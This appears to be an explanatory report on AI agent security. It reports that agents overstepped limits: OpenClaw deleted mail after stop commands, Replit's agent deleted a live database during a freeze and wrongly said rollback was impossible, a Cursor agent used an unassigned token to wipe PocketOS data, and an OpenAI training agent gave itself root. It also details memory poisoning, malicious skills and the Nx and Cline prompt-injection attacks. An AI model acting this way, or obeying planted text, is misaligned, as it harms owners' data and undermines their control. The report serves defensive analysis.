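Opus 4.6 wrote 75% of the false memories to its memory file, and the other models wrote at least 98%. The agents were also more likely to act on a false claim once it was in the file than when it was made in conversation. Opus 4.6 acted on 80% of the claims in its memory file but only 40% of those in the current conversation. This may be because a stored note no longer shows where the claim came from.

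Malicious skills gave the most lopsided results. Some contained harmful written instructions, which the model reads, and others hid the harm in a script.

| Model | Harmful instructions succeeded | Harmful script succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 almost never followed the harmful instructions, but it ran the harmful script every time because it didn't read scripts before running them. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better because it occasionally opened a script first and refused to run it. In one case, a skill for looking up the computer's internet address also deleted the agent's entire workspace in the background. The agent reported the address without mentioning the deletion.

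### A refund that looked routine

On the project's website, Wang and colleagues show how a false memory led to unauthorized refunds. They sent a message asking the agent to note that its owner regularly refunded recent charges to prevent payment disputes. In a later session, they asked it to handle the usual refunds. The agent found the note and issued six refunds totaling $867.97, all in Stripe's test mode. Without the note, it treated a batch of refunds as a serious financial step and asked for confirmation.

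The agent had been cautious because the request was unusual, and the note made it look routine. Stripe's records could have exposed the lie, since they would show no such habit. A false entry in the owner's profile is harder to check because no outside record shows, for example, which backup location an owner prefers. In another case, the researchers listed a web address they controlled as the owner's backup location, and the agent uploaded login keys there when asked to back them up. It still identified the keys as sensitive but treated the destination as authorized.

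The refund attack works only if someone asks for "the usual" refunds. An owner who doesn't regularly make refunds is unlikely to ask for that, so the attacker would probably have to send the second message too. The skill that deleted the workspace is more worrying in this respect, because an owner could trigger it with an ordinary request.

### Defenses that rely on the model

The researchers tried three defenses on Sonnet 4.5, the model their attacks fooled most often. They added safety facts to the agent's memory, such as a reminder that refunds are irreversible, and safety rules to its identity files. They also installed a skill with a checklist for the agent to complete before any consequential action, with questions such as whether the owner had clearly requested the action and whether it could be undone.

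| Defense | Nothing planted | False memory | Altered identity files | Malicious skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules in identity files | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| Checklist, loaded every session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

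The checklist worked best, probably because it made the agent examine each action instead of just giving it more background. But it worked well only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. The agent did not load it on its own, even before sensitive operations, so an owner who installs a security skill but doesn't load it each session gets little protection.

Even with the checklist loaded, malicious skills succeeded 63.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that a script runs without the model examining it, so a checklist for the model cannot stop it. This explains most of the remaining successes but not all. Of the 130 skill attacks, 70 used scripts and 60 used written instructions, and 83 succeeded, so at least 13 successes came from written instructions. The researchers recommend safeguards outside the model, such as running scripts in a sandbox, accepting only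 signed code or having a person approve each script, but they did not test any of these.

### The earlier PASB benchmark

In February 2026, two months before that experiment, Wang, Xu and colleagues presented PASB, a set of security tests for personal agents, in *From Assistant to Double Agent*. They also ran the tests on OpenClaw, but with simulated services and harmless marker text in place of real secrets.

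PASB used 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do damage if misused, such as sending email or transferring money. It placed malicious text in one tool's result to make the agent use a particular skill next. The most effective version of this attack succeeded in 52.7% to 66.8% of trials, depending on the model. Surrounding the prompt with protective text reduced that to between 17.1% and 22.0%.

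Another 160 cases tested whether an attacker could read or alter the agent's memory. Attackers who messaged the agent directly altered long-term memories in 60.4% to 71.5% of trials. With the better of two defenses, they succeeded in about 17% to 20%.

PASB covers many more skills than the April experiment, and its tool attacks do not require the attacker to message the agent. The April experiment tracked planted material through to a later session in which the agent sent an email or deleted a folder. The two experiments' success rates measure different things, so comparing them does not show which attacks are more dangerous.

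PASB's three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini) were already old in February. The newer models tested in April accepted more false memories than those three did. The April messages were probably easier to accept because they read like ordinary notes from an owner.

### How an attacker could plant something

The April experiment tested only one agent program on one computer, and newer models have since replaced the four it used. Security researchers experienced in attacking OpenClaw wrote every attack by hand, so the results show what a skilled attacker could do rather than what an average one does.

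The experiment's most important limit is that the researchers partly assumed the attacker could plant something. They planted false memories and identity entries by messaging the agent as its owner would, but by default OpenClaw ignores unknown senders until the owner approves them. The researchers also assumed the owner had already installed a malicious skill, which is more realistic given how many malicious skills researchers have found on ClawHub.

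Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, criticize earlier work for giving the attacker access to the owner's channel, because an agent has little reason to refuse a file change that its user seems to want. Their attacker could only place text where the agent would find it while working, such as in an email, a web page or a downloaded file. They tested planting and triggering separately. On OpenClaw, planting succeeded in 65.7% of cases and triggering in 69.2%, averaged over four models. Across the agent programs they tested, the file describing the agent's persona was the easiest text file to alter, but altering the file with its operating rules did the most damage.

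These rates overstate how often a typical attack would work. An AI model generated the attacks, and the researchers kept only those that had already succeeded in a trial run on OpenClaw. Before that selection, about 20% of the planting attempts and 46% of the triggering attempts were usable and successful. Even 20% is high for a defender, though, because each successful attack cost less than ten cents to generate.

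In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false memory without the owner noticing and then change the agent's behavior in a later session. Simple attempts written by hand failed every time on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Emails from a model trained to write them succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when the agent checked the mail unattended, and in 75.0% when the owner had asked it to.

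These attacks were much easier to notice when the owner also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. Only 1.8% of attacks then met all three goals, mostly because the agent mentioned the new note. It still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so an owner would have to read the report and delete the note.

### Newer models

Models released after the April experiment are better at refusing obviously malicious notes. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Early attempts to plant text through outside content did not easily succeed, so the researchers put it directly into the agents' files. They ran each combination ten times.

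Neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 followed a planted rule to expose the owner's private login key. But when a planted note presented an outdated software package with known security flaws as a normal project requirement, Opus 4.7 installed it in nine of ten trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. GPT-5.5 also recommended a planted credit card every time, while Opus 4.7 never did. Ten trials give only rough percentages, but the models caught plainly harmful notes much more reliably than ones that looked like routine setup.

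Opus 4.7 often recognized the credit card rule as planted, but usually left it in the file and asked the owner whether to delete it. Caution about editing someone else's files is reasonable, but it leaves the rule in place for the next session. If the owner then switches to a cheaper model, that model may follow the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, followed the login-key rule in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. The researchers attribute the increase to the code it had written in the first session, which made the same harmful code look normal in the second.

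### Learning or resisting tampering

Wang and colleagues also tried to protect the files themselves by telling the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval before writing it. Averaged over the four models, planting fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. (The abstract gives the reduction as 97%, but these averages work out to 94%.) Legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The researchers call this a fundamental trade-off, because the agent learns by writing to the same files that an attacker wants to change.

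The trade-off is real, but the 6% figure probably overstates it. The instruction told the agent to wait for a yes, so many of the missing updates may only have been waiting for approval. If so, in everyday use the owner would have to spend time approving updates, but the agent could still learn. The 5.0% figure may also be too optimistic, because an attacker who can message the agent as its owner could approve the change too. The protection was also just another written instruction, and Sonnet 4.5 still let through 16.8% of the attacks.

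*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an agent remember a claim but not act on it. It modifies OpenClaw to store anything the agent learns from outside in an untrusted area. The part of the agent that reads outside content cannot take outward actions, and the part that acts cannot see the untrusted area. A gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against information that an attacker cannot directly change.

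This reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 trials to 6 across four models, including GPT-5.5, and the agent still completed the owner's task in 458 trials. In a separate test, the gatekeeper approved harmless facts in all 30 trials and the attacker's claim in none, which is much better than blocking nearly every update. However, the researchers designed both the defense and the attacks, and none of their four scenarios involved a malicious skill. The prototype separates its parts through prompts and tool permissions, which the operating system does not enforce. A true claim that nothing in trusted memory can confirm might still need the owner's approval.

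Protection against attackers does not help when the agent writes a bad note on its own. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) examines how ordinary conversations can gradually corrupt the same files. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that even true memories, such as a note that the owner is impatient, could affect the safety settings an agent chose in unrelated work. The rate of such failures rose from 5.1% without memory to more than 50% with it.

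The problem also affects GPT-5.6, a newer model than any in the April experiment. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), researchers told the agent to prioritize speed in one session and let it write a note about that instruction. In later tasks, the note raised the rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons, from 18% to 30% in one and from 7% to 29% in another. Giving the agent a full transcript of the same session had little effect. Most of the notes did not say that the priority applied only to the original task.

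## Malicious packages that used or installed agents on developers' machines

In most of the OpenClaw tests, the researchers started with some access to the agent or its files. Real attackers have gained access through packages, which are code that programmers download from public registries. Installing a package can run a script with the user's privileges, so whoever controls a popular package can run code on thousands of computers. This kind of attack, called a supply-chain attack, existed before AI agents.

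In August 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx tried to use victims' own coding agents to find secrets, though the agents contributed little to the theft. In February 2026, an unauthorized release of the coding agent Cline installed OpenClaw on users' machines. The attacker behind that release probably gained access through an agent.

### How attackers took over Nx

Nx helps programmers build and test large projects, and people install it about six million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account, traces the attack to a pull request, a proposed code change that any GitHub user can submit. An automated job checked the titles of pull requests, but it inserted each title into a command without making sure the computer would treat it as plain text. In this step, which involved no AI, the attackers wrote commands in a title and the job ran them.

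| Step | What made it possible |
| --- | --- |
| Commands in the title ran with the project's rights | The title check had those rights, although outsiders could trigger it |
| The attackers added an altered script and started the release job with it | An old GitHub default gave automated jobs write access, and other software could start the release job |
| The altered script copied Nx's publishing token | The release job had a long-lived token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages |
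| The attackers published malicious versions | npm accepted them without the proof of origin that Nx releases normally carry |
| Malware ran on victims' computers | An npm package can run a script during installation, with the user's privileges |
| The malware started coding agents with their approval prompts off | A program running as the user can start that user's agents and choose their settings |
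| The malware posted the stolen data publicly | The victim was logged in to GitHub's command-line tool |

The attackers published 19 malicious versions of eight packages in about two hours, according to *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025). Strumpflohner says the versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five.

### What the agents did

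The malware looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool and Amazon Q. It prompted any agent it found to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets and write a list of their locations. The first version also instructed the agent not to use root privileges, which the attackers didn't need for reading a developer's keys and wallets.

The attackers reworded the request three times that night. McCarty later ran all four versions on a Mac.

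| What the request described | Claude's success rate | Gemini's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 0% | 100% |
| An authorized security test | 100% | 50% |
| A general search for text and configuration files | 20% | 0% |
| A narrower search for configuration files | 50% | 50% |

Each percentage comes from only a few runs. Claude refused the first request outright, but many of the other attempts failed because an agent searched only the current folder or could not save the list where the malware expected it. Even a successful search was not always useful to a thief, as Claude's list for the supposed security test had 181,071 entries, including readme and license files.

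The agents did worse in the real attack. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about half the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and Gemini less often. Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Many searches with all three tools covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Others failed for mundane reasons, such as an account with no credit left. Overall, the agents helped the attackers extract data in under a quarter of cases.

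GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked credentials, reached a similar figure. The malware called on an agent on 366 systems, and 95 of them (26%) produced the list. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, but Wiz's breakdown suggests that folder limits and faulty setups mattered at least as much. The refusals were also inconsistent, since Wiz saw agents refuse after the attackers added the claim about a security test, but Claude accepted the same claim in McCarty's tests.

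### What the Nx attackers obtained

Wiz counted more than 1,700 users with leaked secrets and more than 2,000 verified secrets. GitGuardian found 2,349 secrets in 1,079 public repositories, about half of them still valid. Very few of the leaked secrets came from the agents' searches. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware uploaded after those searches. Ordinary code in the malware had collected the GitHub and npm tokens directly.

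The attackers did most of the later damage with those GitHub tokens. GitHub deleted the repositories containing the stolen data, but almost 90% of the leaked tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. On August 28, the attackers used leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, from at least 480 accounts. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid.

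Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how the attack affected one company. An employee's code editor updated an Nx plugin, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Attackers used the token to reach the company's automated build system, which had permission to create administrator roles in its Amazon cloud account. Within 72 hours they had full control of that account. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The malware had also tried to use an agent on the employee's computer, but the attackers only needed the token and the build system's excessive permissions.

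### How a bug report reached Cline's release system

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a separate agent, running Claude, to sort incoming bug reports. Any GitHub user could open a report, and the agent that read it could run shell commands, according to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The report's title went straight into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could insert instructions into the prompt.

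The developers had partly isolated this agent. It ran on a temporary machine and could read the project's code but not change it. It also had little access to private data, one part of the lethal trifecta, because the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service.

However, GitHub let all of the project's automated jobs share a cache, which stores downloaded files to save time on later runs. The nightly release job used files from this cache and had Cline's publishing credentials. The cache therefore indirectly connected a job that read strangers' text to one that could publish software.

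| Step | What made it possible |
| --- | --- |
| A bug report's title steered the agent | Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it |
| The agent installed a package containing the attacker's code | The agent had command-line access |
| The code replaced files in the cache | Every automated job could write to the same cache |
| The nightly release job ran the replaced files | The job trusted whatever was in the cache |
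| The attacker copied the publishing tokens | The nightly job's tokens also worked for official releases |
| The attacker published a release | One stolen token still worked after Cline's cleanup |

The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this route and reported it to Cline on January 1, 2026. Khan tried to contact the company several more times, then published the details on February 9 in *Clinejection* (2026). Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the attacker's package every time. As with malicious skills, the harmful script ran without the model reading it.

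Someone had already used the flaw by then. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted bug report from January 28 whose title closely followed test messages Khan had used in a repository that was public at the time. Khan says the account that filed the report belonged to someone else, and Bargury believes the owner was a bug hunter. Khan also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between January 31 and February 3. The attacker's script is gone, so the link between this report and the stolen token is circumstantial, but the dates fit well.

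Cline could still have prevented the malicious release. During the cleanup on February 9, its staff deleted the wrong npm token, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. He forwarded the information to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the credentials.

### The release that installed OpenClaw

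On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Rizwan compared it with the previous version and found that, apart from the version number, the only change was an added script that installed the latest OpenClaw. Cline's official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes the same change.

The security firm StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes and recorded about 4,000 downloads. Cline published a clean version and marked the bad one as deprecated about eight hours after it appeared. Fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected, since automated build systems also download packages. The much more widely used editor extensions were unaffected.

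Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low. OpenClaw is not malicious in itself, and the script did not start its Gateway, so the unwanted agent was on victims' disks but not running.

The attacker could have done far more harm without OpenClaw, because an installation script can copy the files and keys that its user can read. The Nx malware had done this six months earlier. Bargury thinks the harmless choice fits a demonstration better than a criminal campaign.

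### What an agent adds to ordinary malware

Skeptics regard both cases as familiar supply-chain attacks with an AI component. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) treats Nx as one of three attacks that together compromised more than 500 packages. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that the Nx attackers could have had an AI write the search code in advance, tested it and put it in the package. That code would have been more reliable than a live agent and left no record with an AI company.

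The evidence from Nx supports the skeptics. Malware running under a user's account can read the same files as an agent running under that account, so the agent gave the attackers no new access. An agent could have recognized a password in a file with an unremarkable name, but the attackers never used that ability. They asked for files by name or type, and in three of the four requests they told the agent not to read file contents, except at most to check that a file was plain text. Wiz suggests the attackers may have hoped to avoid detection, since security software may trust a known agent and isn't designed for variation in its commands. According to the article, they probably just liked the novelty.

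Cline is a harder case for the skeptics because the attack started with the agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attack combined known weaknesses in a new way. Khan agrees that the parts are old but argues that agents with broad tool access make release systems much easier to enter. Yet the Nx attackers had entered a release system through a pull request title, with no agent involved. Bargury found that the account behind the Cline bug report had also targeted a test project at the software company New Relic a day earlier, hiding commands in a code branch's name, which did not require an agent either.

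A programmer can fix a script like Nx's title check the way database programmers fixed SQL injection, but no equivalent fix exists for a language model. Rizwan considers giving a triage agent a shell "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline removed its triage agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access.

An agent therefore helps an attacker most when it has access that the attacker lacks. Cline's agent let a stranger run commands inside the project's systems, whereas the Nx malware had the victim's full user privileges before it used an agent.

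### Attacks since then

Later malware has still relied mainly on ordinary code. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages that imitated popular tools, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. Their code stole keys, cryptocurrency wallets and data from password managers, and had an ordinary method of surviving cleanup. It also added a malicious tool to the settings of several coding assistants, so that the assistants would read sensitive files and send out their contents.

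In August 2026, a self-spreading program infected more than 400 npm packages, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). An ordinary script searched for credentials, including keys for AI services. The attackers also changed project settings so that the script would run when someone started a Claude Code session or opened an infected project in the code editor VS Code.

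Agents have become much more useful to attackers who supply their own. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a team of agents there. The agents helped compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without a human operator. The poor results from Nx in 2025 are therefore a weak guide to what a thief can now do with an agent, though the victim does not need to have an agent installed.

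### What would have limited the damage

Both projects have stopped publishing with long-lived npm tokens, which can be stolen. Their release systems now prove their identity to npm for each release. Nx also requires a person to approve every release with a second login factor. For developers' own machines, Google Cloud recommends blocking installation scripts or running them in a sandbox, and using short-lived GitHub tokens limited to specific repositories.

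Egress control would have been of limited help against the Nx malware, which sent the stolen data to GitHub, a site most developers' computers need to reach. A sandbox without the developer's GitHub login would have worked better, because the malware uploaded data only if it could create a repository in the victim's account. Wiz believes that an unknown number of other Nx users ran the malware but, for this reason, their secrets were only collected in a file that never left the computer.

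## Harm done by agents with no attacker involved

An agent can destroy its owner's data even when nobody is trying to trick it. In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted mail from the inbox of a Meta researcher who had told it to wait for her approval. Other agents deleted one company's live database in July 2025 and another's in April 2026. In each case, written instructions should have made the agent stop and ask, but its access allowed the deletion and nothing outside the model enforced the instructions.

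### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and tried it for weeks on a test inbox before connecting her real one. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue says she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

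Yue blames the size of the real inbox for what happened next. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a long session nears that limit, the agent's software compacts the older text, replacing it with a shorter summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses detail. The summary apparently kept the cleanup task but lost its condition.

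This explanation is plausible, but Yue was not certain of it. She had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she might have missed something.

Yue noticed the problem on her phone. Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

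Sending only "stop" from the phone would probably have worked. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue saying that this word makes OpenClaw abort its current task. The stop word is built into the software, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Yue's longer messages did not trigger it, but an emergency stop shouldn't depend on the owner remembering the right wording. Version 2026.2.24, released just afterwards, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The message must still contain only a stop phrase, so "Stop don't do anything" might fail even now.

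Reports differ on how much mail Yue lost. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that hundreds of emails were lost. The screenshot fits the smaller figure better, since the command spared recent mail and the messages on the list. The command also moved mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored much of it, though it is unclear whether she did.

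The agent only had to read mail and make suggestions. With read-only access to the mailbox, it could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction. OpenClaw's optional approval prompts would also have kept working after compaction, because the runtime enforces them.

Afterwards, the agent apologized and saved a rule in its memory file requiring it to get approval before acting. A rule in that file generally survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware points out, but an agent can still break a rule that is in its context.

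### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent seems to have caused harm without any attacker. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days that month vibe coding an app on the platform Replit. Replit's agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

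The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. SaaStr says the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters, but those warnings may have been about a different problem. In AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of The Register's report, Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings follows a description of the agent inventing 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin also says in the report that apps like Replit have no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted this.

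According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was the database. The app used the same one for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realized, so an agent experimenting with the test version was working on the real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data, but it worked when Lemkin tried it. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after seeing empty query results. Such explanations deserve little weight, because a model can give a plausible reason for its actions whether or not that reason is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback, which was much easier to check.

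Replit responded by separating the two databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify live data and can only read it through a copy. Changes to the database's structure still reach the live database when the user publishes an update, but the user must approve them first.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies, lost its live database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

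The agent had no credential for deleting the volume, so it looked for one and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held live data and its own backups, and the agent deleted both with a single command in nine seconds.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This account is more believable than the Replit agent's because it fits the task, though it is still an explanation after the fact. The agent also had a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. In its explanation, it treated the deletion as a violation of that rule, although the rule mentioned commands for Git, the version-control program, and read very literally might not cover storage volumes.

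PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported, so the lasting loss was much smaller than Crane's original post suggested.

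Crane blames Cursor and Railway. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that he also faced criticism, and PocketOS could have reduced the damage by keeping a recent backup elsewhere. But Crane says that Railway never warned him how much the token allowed, and that he would not have stored it if he had known.

### The post with the wrong timestamp

At PocketOS, the agent misunderstood what its command would delete, but it also used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which its models left a test environment, describes a clearer example of such credential use.

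During training, an agent was told to publish a post on a locally run social media site, with the post's "updated" time showing noon on April 22, 2025. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with root privileges. It used the browser to edit the settings that control who may act as root, gave itself root access, and then changed the time through one of the computer's running processes.

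The agent understood the task, and OpenAI does not report that the agent forgot any limit. It found access its designers had not meant to provide and used it to finish the task. The training system then rewarded the result, which makes similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the later incident.

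In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the stored original and copied it exactly, which also earned a reward. OpenAI argues that the boundary is hard to draw because people often want an agent to find shortcuts. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't much use. But the PocketOS agent was also working around an obstacle when it went looking for a token.

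### What would have contained each accident

The same safeguard does not work for every cause.

| Cause | Case | What would have contained the harm | What would have helped little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstanding what a command affects | PocketOS | A token limited to web addresses; delayed deletion; a recent backup stored elsewhere | Another written rule |
| Losing a limit | Yue's inbox | Read-only access; approval enforced by the runtime | A separate computer, because the mail was in an online account |
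| Ignoring a limit | Replit | A separate test database; read-only access to live data | More warnings in the chat |
| Using unintended access to finish a task | The timestamp | A browser running without root privileges | A backup, because the agent would still have root |

A separate account on the computer would have helped at PocketOS too, if that account could not open the file containing the token. It would not have helped with Yue's inbox, because the agent needed access to it to do its job. Her test inbox was in effect a separate account, but it protected her real mail only until she connected her real inbox.

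Read-only access protects data from deletion whether the agent misunderstands something or forgets an instruction. It is less reliable against an agent that looks for other ways to get access. If the PocketOS agent had been unable to delete the volume with its own credentials but could still read the stray token, it would have deleted the volume anyway.

### Approving requests by habit

Requiring confirmation before each risky step might have prevented the deletions at Replit and PocketOS and in Yue's inbox, but only if the owner had read the requests. People have ordinary reasons to approve requests without reading them: almost all are legitimate, saying yes lets the work continue, and checking takes time. If an agent asked for approval 50 times a day and made one dangerous request every two months, the owner would see about 3,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and would probably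 have stopped reading long before it arrived.

People also become willing to grant an agent more access after weeks without trouble. Yue called the accident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked well on the test inbox.

Requests for approval also make an agent less useful. Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis describing an agent that did eight hours of work overnight, which it couldn't have done if it had waited for him. Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI consultancy, told Goldman that most people either trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or check everything and wonder why AI has made more work. Whitehead recommends deciding beforehand which tasks an agent may complete alone, which need a quick review and which only a person should do.

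Even an attentive owner may not understand what an agent is asking to do. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, so a developer who saw it might not have realized that the volume held live data. Railway was in a better position to give a useful warning. Crane wants providers to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Having to type "DELETE" would slow down a careless person, but an agent can type the word itself.

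### Making actions reversible

Delayed deletion requires less of the owner. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface for other programs, deleted them immediately. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that automated scripts had relied on this behavior. Immediate deletion was reasonable when programs calling the API followed steps that a person had written in advance. An agent can improvise, so it needs the same protection as a person using the website. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

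Replit similarly keeps a removed live database for seven days. However, according to its documentation, the data in a column is lost if a user renames the column and does not confirm the change as a rename when publishing. A user who clicks through the questions out of habit could lose data that the agent can't change.

A delay before permanent deletion helps only if someone notices in time and the agent can't empty the trash itself. It can't undo a sent email, a completed payment or a disclosed password. If agents asked for confirmation only before actions like these, owners would get fewer requests and be more likely to read them.

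### How often this happens

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if the problem looks large, though the true number of accidents could easily be much higher. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents are running with enough access to do damage.

The public record of these accidents depends heavily on who reports them and who picks up the reports. The AI Incident Database (2026) created its entry for Yue's accident on June 18, almost four months after newspapers and technology sites covered it. The OECD's incident monitor collects its cases from news reports, which are unlikely to cover an accident like the one described in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*. In that post on Railway's support forum, a user called johanstivenrengifo complained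 that an agent asked to analyze a connection error had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups.

The cases that do make the news tend to be dramatic. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation against Claude Code, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports the loss of months of work. Early reports can also overstate how much data is permanently lost, since Lemkin and Crane both eventually got theirs back.

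Error rates don't establish how often agents cause harm either. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that an agent that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. But most mistakes destroy nothing, and an agent can often correct the ones it makes. Experiments such as *The Memory Trap* measure unsafe actions more directly, but on tasks that the researchers chose. Some real accidents probably go uncounted because the owner hasn't noticed that a file is missing.

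## Four personal agents compared on how well they are confined

Some newer personal agents enforce limits outside the model instead of relying on written instructions, which failed at Replit and PocketOS. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three alternatives with more protection. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot. The sandboxes protected the host computer well, but they do much less to protect the accounts an owner connects, because an agent can misuse a mailbox without leaving its sandbox.

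### The runtime as a kernel

On an ordinary computer, a program can't read the disk directly. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel in a fixed format. The kernel grants or refuses the request based on the user's rights, regardless of why the program made it. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's runtime should work the same way. They compare the model to a user who might fall for a phishing email, tools to system calls, and skills to programs. A runtime that checks every request should stay safe even if an attacker fully controls the model.

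All four agents that the researchers studied control file access and process incoming text at the same privilege level, so a fault in one part can undermine the other. A kernel gives each program its own memory, whereas these agents put the output of every tool into one shared text. The researchers suggest running each skill in a fresh context that contains only the data it needs, which none of the four agents did.

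A runtime built like a kernel wouldn't stop a personal agent with access to a mail account from sending a foolish email, just as a kernel doesn't stop a person from sending one.

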